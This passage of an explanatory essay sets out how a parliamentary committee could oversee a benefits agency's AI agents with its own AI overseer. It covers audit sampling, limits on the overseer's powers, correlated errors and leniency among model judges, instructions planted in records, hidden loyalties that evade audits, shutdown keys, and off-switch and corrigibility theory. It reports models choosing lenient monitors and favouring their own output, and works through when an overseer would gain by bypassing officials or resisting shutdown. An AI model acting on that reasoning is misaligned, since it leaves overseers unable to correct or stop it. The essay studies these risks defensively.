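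Totals can still reveal facts about individuals. Suppose one query finds 412 refusals in a town, and the same query without one claimant's address finds 411. Anyone who sees both totals knows that this claimant was refused. A rule against releasing small counts would not prevent this, because both numbers are large. The office would have to block such overlapping queries or add small random errors to the totals.

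A zero-knowledge proof would reduce the need to trust whoever runs the query. It is mathematical evidence that a statement about hidden data is true, and it reveals nothing else about the data. The agency could prove that the log under Tuesday's root contains exactly 107 payments without a register match, and the committee could verify this without seeing any records.

Such proofs work well for exact, simple calculations. They are much less practical for judgements, because proving that a large language model read the records and found nothing suspicious takes far more computing than having it read them. They also cover only what is in the log. A proof would still be valid if a payment bypassed the recorder or an agent wrote a false note. For now, the committee could reasonably use proofs for a few fixed totals and rely on its staff for the rest.

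### Reading runs that raised no alarm

Staff must also check runs that the overseer did not flag, since these may contain misconduct that nobody thought to test for. Each evening, after the agency has lodged the day's final root, the audit office can pick unflagged runs at random. The agency must then produce those runs and prove that they were in the log. Because the office picks the runs after the root is lodged, nobody at the agency knows in advance which runs to alter. A run that the agency cannot produce should count as a violation, because otherwise the agency could hide misconduct by discarding the records.

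If a share *p* of the unflagged runs are violations, the chance that *n* random runs include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, staff set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n`

For 300 runs, the result is 1%. If 1% or more of the unflagged runs were violations, staff would get a clean sample of 300 less than 5% of the time. After a clean sample, staff can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The table applies this to the roughly 99,000 runs a day that the agency's reviewer model leaves unflagged at its middle alarm threshold.

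| Clean runs in the sample | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations a day this still allows | Reading time at ten minutes a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 990 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | 5,000 hours |

Checking a sample of 300 runs takes one person a little over a week. This is worth doing because a clean sample rules out a fault that affects several runs in every hundred, but it provides very little evidence about serious violations. In the worked example, the reviewer misses about one serious violation a day, or one in 99,000 unflagged runs. Showing that the rate is no higher than that would require checking about 297,000 runs and finding no serious violations. That would take nearly 50,000 hours, or 25 people working full time for a year.

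Staff reading 300 runs a week would reach 30,000 in just under two years, but the agency would probably have changed models several times by then, so the bound would describe a mixture of old ones. The bound also assumes that readers recognise every violation. If they recognise only 60% and find none in 300 runs, the bound is about 1.7% instead of 1%. Even when readers recognise every violation, finding one in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

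Random sampling is impractical for ruling out the worst events when they are very rare. Suppose that once a year, or once in 36.5 million runs, one of the agency's agents sends a domestic violence victim's new address to her former partner. Ruling out that rate would take a sample of about 110 million runs without such a disclosure. The agents take three years to complete that many runs, and in that time they would disclose about three victims' addresses.

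For these cases, the committee has to narrow the search. If a fixed rule picks out every run that opens a protected address, and there are 60 a day, people can read them all in ten hours. The rule should be broad enough to include doubtful cases, because any run it leaves out stays among the other 99,000.

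## Limiting what the overseer may do

Officers can read all 60 of the day's runs that open a protected address, but by then an address may already have reached the wrong person. To prevent that, the committee would have to let the overseer act before anyone has read the run. Each power the committee grants would prevent some harm but also increase the damage a faulty or misused overseer could do.

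### Six powers, from reading to changing the agents

The table ranks the powers by how badly a mistake could disrupt claimants' payments. Each power depends on at least some of those above it.

| Power | Protection it adds | Danger it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Read records | None alone, but the overseer can do nothing without it | Somebody can use it to look up individuals |
| Flag runs | Staff know which of 100,000 runs to read | Staff waste time on false alarms and may ignore unflagged runs |
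| Report to the committee | The agency can't keep the problem to itself | A false report can damage an official or a claimant |
| Pause a run | A payment or disclosure stops before it takes effect | Each false alarm delays somebody's claim |
| Revoke permissions | A fault that affects many runs stops at once | One mistake can stop about 31,000 payments a day |
| Change the agents | The cause of a fault disappears sooner | The overseer's own errors can spread to every claim |

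For privacy the order would be different, because reading is already enough to build a file on somebody.

If the overseer paused only the runs that both the reviewer model and the investigating agent considered suspect, it would pause about 28 a day in the worked example. About 20 of those would be harmless, so about 20 claimants would wait needlessly. Revoking a permission is much riskier, because the agency's agents share the same permission to make payments. Revoking it by mistake would hold up about 1,300 payments an hour until somebody restored it.

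The committee should probably never let the overseer change the agents. If the overseer rewrote their instructions, it would later have to judge runs that resulted from its own changes. The agency's director could also, with some justification, blame the committee's software for the next improper payment.

### When read-only access is too slow

Read-only access is the natural starting point because the committee doesn't yet know how often the overseer is wrong. While the overseer can only read and report, its mistakes waste staff time and perhaps cause some embarrassment, but no tenant loses her rent money. The committee can measure the error rate for a few months and then decide whether to grant more access.

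The overseer's login credentials, as well as its instructions, should limit what it can do. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code that forbids its models to expand their scope without authorisation. That rule is sensible, but a model might break it. If the payment system rejects the overseer's credentials, the overseer can't stop a payment, whatever it tries.

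Read-only access is too slow when serious harm accumulates before a person can respond:

`harm done = harmful actions per hour × hours until somebody stops them`

Suppose a report arrives at 18:00 on Friday and nobody reads it until 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours later. At 107 a day, the agents would make about 281 more payments without a register match, worth about 39,000. The agency can ask for that money back. But if a fault disclosed two protected addresses an hour, 126 people would be in danger by Monday, and nobody could undo the disclosures. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s finding that agents' failures are distinctively risky because people have fewer chances to intervene.

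A pause is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the delay it is likely to cause. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is genuine, the overseer should pause a run when:

`harm prevented > cost of a needless delay × (1 − p) / p`

In the worked example, about 29% of the alarms are genuine after both layers, so to justify acting on an alarm, the harm must be at least 2.5 times as bad as a needless delay. With only the reviewer, fewer than 1% are genuine, and the harm must be about 111 times as bad. Disclosing an address would be harmful enough in either case, but an improper payment of 140 might not be, even with both layers.

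The committee's overseer could send an alert to the agency's gateway, which would hold the run under a rule the agency had agreed to in advance, so the overseer wouldn't need the power to hold runs itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices reach a preset level so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. The hold could cover a single run and end after four hours unless an officer extends it. A false alarm would delay one claimant by an afternoon. But a real violation would go ahead if no officer reviewed it in time, so holds on protected addresses should last until somebody decides.

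### The same blind spots as the agents

An overseer may overlook a violation for the same reason that the agent committed it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two large sets of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong.

| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed among wrong answers |
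|---|---|---|---|
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In a third test, 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and the differences between their ratings and human ratings were correlated too. That task is closer to judging a benefits claim, though people can reasonably disagree about the right rating.

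Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the measure removes the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

`similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

Researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

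Newer models seem to have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected if their errors were independent.

None of these studies tested monitors on agents' records. Still, the tenant's agent reasoned that new tenancies often appear late in the register, and an overseer running on a similar model could easily accept that reasoning.

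### Leniency towards similar models

Shared errors can make a judge lenient without favouritism. If the judge would have given the same wrong answer, it marks that answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Goel and colleagues measured the effect with nine judges and 39 other models. The judges marked free-text answers without an answer key, and the researchers compared their marks with the models' accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The similar models were often more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

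In one case, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. Their scores on the multiple-choice questions were 41% and 51%, so an agency that relied on this judge would have bought the worse model. The study shows a correlation, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that proving a cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

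Evidence from 2026 on whether AI judges favour their own model family is mixed. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tested four judges on how well AI agents handled customer complaints, and each favoured its own family most. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much smaller for GPT-5. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) found no such preference when models scored answers against structured regulatory criteria, but recommends repeating the test with more judges before generalising. If the result holds, the committee could reduce leniency by asking the overseer narrow questions, such as "Did the register return a match before the payment?" rather than "Was this run acceptable?"

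Models also judge their own actions more leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models in coding and computer-use tasks. In one coding test, when a model rated code in a new conversation, it would score a working piece above a faulty one about 99% of the time. The figure fell to 89% when the model rated code it had just written in the same response.

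Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias arose when the code appeared in the model's own earlier output, so a developer can largely avoid it by starting a new conversation for the review. But a developer who tested the monitor only on other models' code would have measured 99% in either format and missed the problem. The benefits agency should therefore test the overseer in the same setup it will use in practice.

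An operator might also let its agents request a review when they think they need one. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave models a choice of monitors, and most picked the most lenient one. Their stated reason was efficiency, but the pattern of their choices did not fit it. Neither the agents nor the agency that runs them should choose the overseer.

### Instructions hidden in the records

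The records contain text from people who may want to influence the overseer, such as a landlord's letter or a claimant's upload. A language model receives its instructions and the records as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in a letter as an instruction. Khullar and colleagues found that models sometimes follow unsafe instructions planted in the files they work on. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the resulting code if it reviewed the code as its own work rather than afresh.

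If the overseer has read-only access, a successful attack of this kind could hide a violation or produce a false report. If the overseer could also revoke permissions, a stranger's letter might stop the country's housing payments. The agency can reduce the risk by giving no tools to the model that reads the records. The model could output only a score and a list of event numbers, which ordinary software would check before passing them on. The model could still give the wrong score, so the fixed rules, which a letter cannot change, should run separately.

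### A loyalty built in by the maker

A model may also have a hidden loyalty, meaning that somebody trained it to secretly favour a particular person or organisation. Such an overseer might report every improper payment accurately until one implicated the minister it was trained to protect.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to favour one politician in certain situations and behave normally otherwise. Auditors who could only question the models found nothing in their standard tests unless they knew whom the models favoured. Even when they knew, no method exposed the loyalty in more than 17% of attempts. A monitor that checked samples of the training data did better, although it became less precise when the planted examples were rarer. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and a loyalty in a frontier model could be easier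 or harder to find.

Committee staff could change only the official's name or party in the records of a violation and compare the overseer's reports. But they would have to guess whom the model might favour, and Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that they would often miss the favouritism even if they guessed correctly. The contract should therefore give independent testers access to the training data and the weights.

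FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from a US think tank, argues that the executive branch has a conflict of interest in evaluating AI models, because it also buys them, controls chip exports and enforces competition law. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. The commentary calls evaluation "dual-use", because officials who can check a model for loyalties may also be able to influence how it behaves. A company might also bias its model without being asked, to please its largest customer.

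The commentary doesn't claim that any government has done this. The closest precedent it gives is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts. A federal appeals court found that the pressure was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. FAI suggests giving the testing to the GAO or a similarly insulated body. In another version of the piece, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman also suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to give Congress technical advice. Either would answer to Congress, which removes the executive's conflict of interest but leaves the risk that a majority in Congress would want AI that is loyal to it.

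### Misuse by the committee

A perfectly faithful overseer would still be dangerous if the committee misused it, even though every report it produced would be true. The chair might ask it to list every housing claim by members of a rival's family, or to look for violations only in districts the opposition governs.

Reading everyone's file used to require a large staff, some of whom might have objected or told outsiders. The research agenda in Lawfare asks what reforms would be necessary if the cost of automated intelligence gathering and analysis approached zero. The question is about national security agencies, but an overseer that reads 100,000 benefits runs a day already comes close to that cost. The agenda also describes Congress as driven by partisanship, so the committee can't rely on its members' restraint.

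Like the committee's staff, the overseer could work on records with the names removed, while the audit office holds the key that links the records to people. To see a name, a member would need to give a reason and get agreement from someone in the other party. The overseer's instructions and search terms should go into a tamper-evident log that both parties can read. The opposition could then see any instruction to search only its districts.

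### Staff who stop checking

People tend to check a system less as it builds a record of being right, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Suppose the overseer sends 50 reports a day and 98% are correct. An officer who checks the evidence behind every report will find about one error a day, and the other 49 reports will be correct, as she expected. If she stops checking, the committee will make about one false accusation a day and won't be able to tell from the reports which one it is.

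Legislatures may be especially tempted to rely on such a system. In written testimony to Congress, Noveck (2025) reported that congressional committee staff was about 40% smaller than in 1980, and that Congress's in-house expertise, at bodies such as the GAO, had shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. Americans also send Congress more than 81 million messages a year. Staff would therefore have little time to check an overseer, though it doesn't follow that they would stop checking it.

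Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions change after somebody challenges them. If staff have accepted 400 reports in a row, either the overseer is very accurate or staff are not reading the evidence. The audit office can find out which by inserting a few false reports and recording how many the staff reject. It would have to withdraw any they accept before the committee acts on them.

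### Who oversees the overseer?

These failures give new force to an old objection:

1. Nobody should rely on an AI system for important work unless something checks it.
2. An overseer is an AI system that does important work.
3. So something must check the overseer, and if that is also an AI system, something must check it too.
4. The chain cannot go on for ever, so it ends in a system that nobody has checked.

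The fourth step doesn't follow from the others, because the chain can end in something that isn't an AI system, such as a person or a rule simple enough for a person to verify, or two systems can check each other. The first step is too simple, because how much checking a system needs depends on what it can do. An overseer that can only read and report needs less checking than an agent that can move money.

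But the objection is right that adding more AI overseers does little by itself. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied chains in which a trusted weaker system checks a stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to preserve it. They used the results to estimate how skill on each side rises with general ability, measured by Elo ratings, as in chess. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven.

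The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. Each figure uses the best number of steps for that game.

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate between two models | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden culprit in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding deliberate flaws in computer code | 10.0% |
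| Preventing an AI's escape in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In general, the overseer's chance of success fell further as the gap in ability between it and the system it was checking widened. Every step of oversight has to succeed, so two steps with a 70% chance each give a 49% chance overall. Extra steps helped in games where greater ability benefited the overseer more than the system. In the coding game, where greater ability benefited the system more, a single step was best once the gap was large.

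These figures are projections from simple games. The researchers instructed the models to deceive and assumed that each step was independent. The benefits agency could also avoid the gap by choosing an overseer as capable as its agents. However, Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that capable models share more of their mistakes. Such an overseer may therefore approve an action for the same mistaken reasons the agents had for taking it. A weaker overseer may be unable to follow what the agents did.

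### Four ways to end the chain

An official can read all of a fixed rule, such as one that compares each payment with the register, and confirm that it works as intended. The chain of oversight ends with such a rule, but only for violations that somebody can define in advance. An official cannot check a cheaper AI model this way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of judge and found that they tended to make the same errors. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such judge. The comparison covered only two of these cheaper judges, but no official could have read through either to see why it was wrong.

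Buying monitors from different makers helps less than most people would expect. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group is worth from the number of judges, *n*, and the average correlation between their errors, *r*:

`independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)`

The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models were equivalent to about 3.5. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07.

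An agency that wants a second opinion should look for a model with a different level of capability, as well as one from a different company. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the group's value from the equivalent of 1.9 independent models to 3.8. The mixed group's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three leading models from different companies on one set of questions (91.5% against 93.3%), but more accurate on a set about safety (71.3% against 68.0%). Using monitors from different companies still helps against hidden loyalties, because both companies would have to favour the same person for both monitors to hide the same violation.

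Random checks by people put someone accountable for the result at the end of the chain of oversight, but they reveal little about rare violations. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control requires a person who can notice that something is badly wrong, dispute the decision, halt the system and undo its effects, and who would face consequences for not acting. A model faces no such consequences, so a named person should make the final decision even where the model is more accurate.

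The fourth way is to have rival principals. The majority and the opposition each choose an overseer and run it on the same records, so each has a reason to expose what the other's overseer leaves out. This is the best protection against misuse by the chair, and it also makes loyalty to one party easier to notice. It fails when both parties want to ignore the same problem, such as unlawful refusals of an unpopular group's claims, or when both overseers run on similar models. It also doubles the number of people who can read claimants' files.

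I would combine fixed rules with two dissimilar monitors and give the reports to both parties.

Each of these covers some failures the others miss, and the fixed rules give officials at least one check they can verify completely.

### Limits an outsider could verify

An agency could promise all of this and do none of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that any answer about control should include a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that people have used or tested. They describe a stop that nobody has ever tried as "a claim, not a fact". The same standard works for the overseer's limits:

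| Limit | How an outsider could verify it |
|---|---|
| The overseer can read records but cannot pay, refuse or change anything | Try a harmless test payment with its credentials and confirm that the payment system refuses it |
| Any hold covers one run and ends on time, except for protected addresses | Trigger a hold on an invented claim and time it |
| The overseer cannot change its own permissions, instructions or alarm threshold | Match each change in the log to a named official's signed approval |
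| The agency did not choose the overseer | Read the contract and the record of who selected it |
| At least one check is a fixed rule | Read the rule and run it on known violations |
| Nobody can see a claimant's name without a reason and the other party's consent | Pick name requests at random and ask for both |
| The overseer treats officials of all parties alike | Swap the names in test records and publish the difference in results |
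| Staff check the reports they receive | Insert false reports and publish the share that staff reject |
| A named person can switch the overseer off | Watch that person do it, and record the date |

An overseer could pass all these tests and still have a hidden loyalty, because the name swaps cover only the officials that testers think to include. The first limit therefore matters most. A disloyal overseer with read-only credentials could hide a violation from the committee, but it could not stop anyone's housing benefit.

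## Making sure the overseer can be switched off

The benefits committee has to decide who can turn its overseer off. If the agency's director can do it, she can do it just before an embarrassing report, and the oversight is worth little. If nobody can do it easily, a faulty overseer may keep accusing officials or holding up claims, and people have lost control of it. The people the overseer serves should be able to turn it off easily, but the people it watches should not be able to turn it off at all. These groups can overlap. For example, the committee's chair may belong to the same party as the minister in charge of the agency.

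### Who holds the key

Giving the chair the only shutdown key is the fastest arrangement, because she could stop a faulty overseer within minutes. But she might be absent, mistaken or under pressure from the minister.

The committee could instead give one key to the majority and one to the opposition. Suppose the two parties decide independently, and each has a 10% chance of wanting to stop a sound overseer and a 10% chance of refusing to stop a faulty one.

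| Rule | Chance of stopping a sound overseer | Chance of failing to stop a faulty one |
|---|---|---|
| One party holds the only key | 10% | 10% |
| A stop needs both keys | 1% | 19% |
| Either key is enough | 19% | 1% |

Requiring a second key makes mistaken stops less likely, but it also makes it more likely that the overseer keeps running when it should be stopped. The committee can do better by treating short and long stops differently. Either party alone could pause the overseer for 24 hours, perhaps twice a year, while a longer stop would need both keys.

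The overseer's login credentials could expire every 90 days unless the committee votes to renew them, so that stopping it wouldn't depend on someone being willing to shut it down. But a fault that appears the day after a vote could continue for 89 days, so the committee would still need a way to switch the overseer off in an emergency.

A court is more independent than either party, but slower. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how US law handles this tradeoff. An inspector who finds an imminent danger in a workplace cannot close the workplace, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order for up to sixty days if going to court is impracticable. The committee could adopt a similar rule and require a court to decide on any stop longer than sixty days.

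### What happens to the agents

The effects of each arrangement depend on whether the agency's agents stop when the overseer stops (fail-closed) or carry on without it (fail-open).

| Who can stop the overseer | Fail-closed agents | Fail-open agents |
|---|---|---|
| The chair alone | One person can halt about 31,000 payments a day, so she may never dare to act | One person can leave 100,000 runs a day unwatched |
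| Both parties together | A mistaken halt is unlikely, but either party can keep a faulty overseer running | Neither party can end the oversight alone, but both might agree to ignore the same problem |
| Nobody needs to act, because approval lapses | A missed vote stops the housing payments, so members renew without looking | Opponents of oversight need only delay a vote |
| A court | A judge will hesitate to stop tenants' rent money | A judge can act with less risk to tenants, but the agency may sue to escape scrutiny |

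If the agents stop whenever the overseer is off (fail-closed), an agency has less reason to sabotage it, because doing so would stop the agency's own payments. But a software fault or a hacker could then halt the country's housing benefit. If the agents keep running (fail-open), tenants still get their money, but an agency that disables the overseer gains a period without supervision. That period matters less if a separate recorder keeps logging, because the committee could have the missed runs read later. This would cost about $5,000 per day of backlog at the invented price used earlier, and it couldn't undo a disclosure.

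Chemical plants offer a better model than either extreme. Cutting the power to a running plant can cause the explosion or leak that the operators wanted to avoid, so they shut it down in a fixed order. Perez explains that in a common design, losing power or a signal moves the plant to a safe state that engineers chose in advance. Attackers can also target the safety system itself. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram its safety controllers. They discovered it only because the malware accidentally shut the plant down.

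For the benefits agency, a safe state might mean that agents keep paying existing awards but stop changing them, stop opening protected addresses, and send new claims to officers. The tenant from the earlier example would still receive her 640 a month, but her increase of 70 would be delayed. The agency would also have to deal with payments its agents had already scheduled, since stopping an agent doesn't cancel the instructions it has sent.

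The companies and governments behind the overseer's model may also be able to switch it off. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. A committee whose overseer ran on Fable 5 could have lost it for 19 days without any say. The committee should keep a tested replacement from another company, preferably in another country.

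### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under paragraph 4(e), as Perez quotes it, the person overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that stops it in a safe state. The provider must build this capability, and the deployer must ensure that people exercise oversight in practice.

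Perez criticises the article for not specifying who may order a halt, what evidence they need, or what happens if they stop the system too late or without good reason. Another article requires deployers to suspend a system when they have reason to think it poses certain risks, but it doesn't settle these questions or the conditions for restarting.

From December 2027, the duty would most likely apply to the benefits agency's agents that decide claims. It is less clear whether it would also apply to the overseer. An overseer that only reads and reports doesn't decide claims, but one that can hold payments comes closer to doing so. The legislature shouldn't leave this to interpretation. It can specify in the law that sets up the overseer who may stop the overseer, what the agents must then do, and who may restart it.

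Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when to resume.

He also had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal authority when the harm was informational or economic, and mostly technical capacity when the harm was physical or the system was an agent. The 80% may overstate how often stops fail, because an early stop can prevent the harm that would have put a case in the database. The benefits agency still has reason to check both its legal authority and its technical capacity to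 stop its systems, since they are agents that can cause economic harm.

### When a system gains from accepting shutdown

The committee's keys are of little use if the overseer can resist being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a rational AI system would have a reason to resist. In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure how much she would value a particular action. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

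Suppose the overseer can hold a batch of payments that it considers fraudulent. The hold is worth +10 if the overseer is right, which has a probability of 0.95, and −20 if it is wrong and tenants lose money they are owed. Acting without asking is therefore worth:

`0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5`

An official who always decides correctly would allow the good holds and stop the bad ones. Stopping is worth 0, so deferring to her is worth 0.95 × 10, or 9.5. The overseer gains 1 because she catches its mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether by stopping a good hold or allowing a bad one, deferring is worth:

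`0.95 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.05 × e × (−20) = 9.5 − 10.5e`

This equals 8.5 when *e* is 1/10.5, or about 9.5%. If officials err more often than that, the overseer does better by bypassing them. The limit depends heavily on how sure the overseer is that it is right:

| Overseer's estimate of the chance that it is wrong | Official's error rate above which deferring no longer pays |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% |
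| 1% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% |

The same reasoning applies if the action is staying on after the committee orders a shutdown. An overseer that is almost certain it protects the public would defer only to an almost perfect committee. It might also find evidence against the committee in the logs. If staff accepted 30% of the false reports in the audit office's tests, and the overseer took that as their error rate, deferring would be worth about 6.4, well below 8.5.

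Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it seems right not to give the toddler an off switch. The danger for the committee is that the overseer could calculate that elected legislators shouldn't have one either.

They propose building systems that are suitably uncertain about what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the person is imperfectly rational, the robot must be uncertain for it to leave its off switch alone. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it stops being useful. If an overseer asked about every one of 100,000 runs, the committee would be back to reading them all.

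The original model also assumes that the robot knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code is old or new, and only the person knows which version of the operating system she has. All four combinations are equally likely.

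| Operating system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average value of −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it has an average value of +2. The overall average is then 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the overall average rises to 1.75. So even a perfectly rational person, whose interests the assistant fully shares, can do better if the assistant sometimes acts without asking her.

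This is close to the committee's situation, because the overseer reads records that no legislator has time to read. Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information can sometimes make the AI defer less. They also prove that if the person knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer without making the outcome worse. The committee can't know everything the overseer knows about 100,000 runs, but it can for a single decision. Before either party uses its key, its staff could see all the evidence relevant to that decision.

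These results describe ideal systems that calculate the value of each option. Developers don't build language models that way, so the game may be a poor guide to how often a language model would resist being switched off. The game does explain why an overseer that is confident its purpose is good would be harder to control.

### Designing a system that accepts shutdown

Nate Soares and colleagues defined a corrigible system in 2015, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates their definition. A corrigible system tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

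Soares and colleagues tried to add this property to a system without otherwise changing its behaviour. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best they could achieve was a system indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. An indifferent overseer would have no reason to resist the committee or to stay on.

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a different danger, that a system may learn from interruptions. Suppose the supplier rewards the overseer for every run it reviews, and the chair pauses it whenever it reports on a minister. The overseer would get more reward by leaving ministers out of its reports. Orseau and Armstrong showed that if people limit how often they interrupt, some learning methods can learn the same behaviour as they would without interruptions. That makes a system "safely interruptible" during learning, but it doesn't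 guarantee that a system which already understands its off switch will leave it alone.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) defines the problem as designing a system that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that systems meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause the button press, even when they have to give something up to do so. For example, an overseer whose only goal is to find violations might find eight a day while it is on and none while it is off, so it would do better by preventing shutdown. If its only goal were to avoid false accusations, it would do better by causing its own shutdown, because it can't accuse anyone while it is off.

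Thorstad doubts that these theorems show shutdown to be difficult in practice. He compares the system to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The system learns from a shutdown request that somebody thinks its work is doing harm. If it cares about that person's wishes, or believes the person has good reasons, it may prefer to stop.

His reply is persuasive for most agents but weaker for an overseer. The committee wants the overseer to be suspicious of officials who have something to hide, and those officials have a motive to switch it off. If an order to stop arrives just as the overseer finds evidence against a minister, the overseer could reasonably conclude that the order is corrupt. The safest rule is that the overseer reports the order and obeys it anyway. Separate software could send every shutdown order to both parties and the audit office before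 carrying it out, so that people decide whether it was corrupt.

Thornley proposes giving the system incomplete preferences, so that it ranks two courses of action only if they keep it running for the same length of time. The overseer would prefer finding ten violations this month to finding eight, but it would have no preference between running for one month and running for twelve. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent overseer would choose the twelve months once they included one more violation to find, whereas an overseer with incomplete preferences would still have no preference.

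Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested a version of this in 2026 by training agents in simple grid games. They rewarded the agents for collecting coins and for varying how long they kept the game going. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly, but Thorstad objects that varying the length makes them give up too many coins. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and two in a long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long game and gets two coins, while Cullen's agent chooses each half the time and averages 1.5. If the long game offered 100 coins, Cullen's agent would average only 50.5.

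This drawback seems acceptable for an overseer, because the committee doesn't want the overseer to decide how long it runs, and ordinary software can restart it after a crash. It is less clear whether results from grid games would hold for a large language model that reads benefit claims.

Developers might also try penalising disobedience to a shutdown order very heavily. According to Perez's summary, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves that no finite penalty is enough. If a system loses 1,000 points for disobeying and earns 10 for each day of work, it comes out ahead after 101 days. The system would instead have to put obedience first and consider its other goals only when choosing between equally obedient options. This works only if everything around the system can cope with a sudden stop, so an overseer that always obeys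 is dangerous if the agency's payments depend on it and have no safe state.

### Do models resist shutdown?

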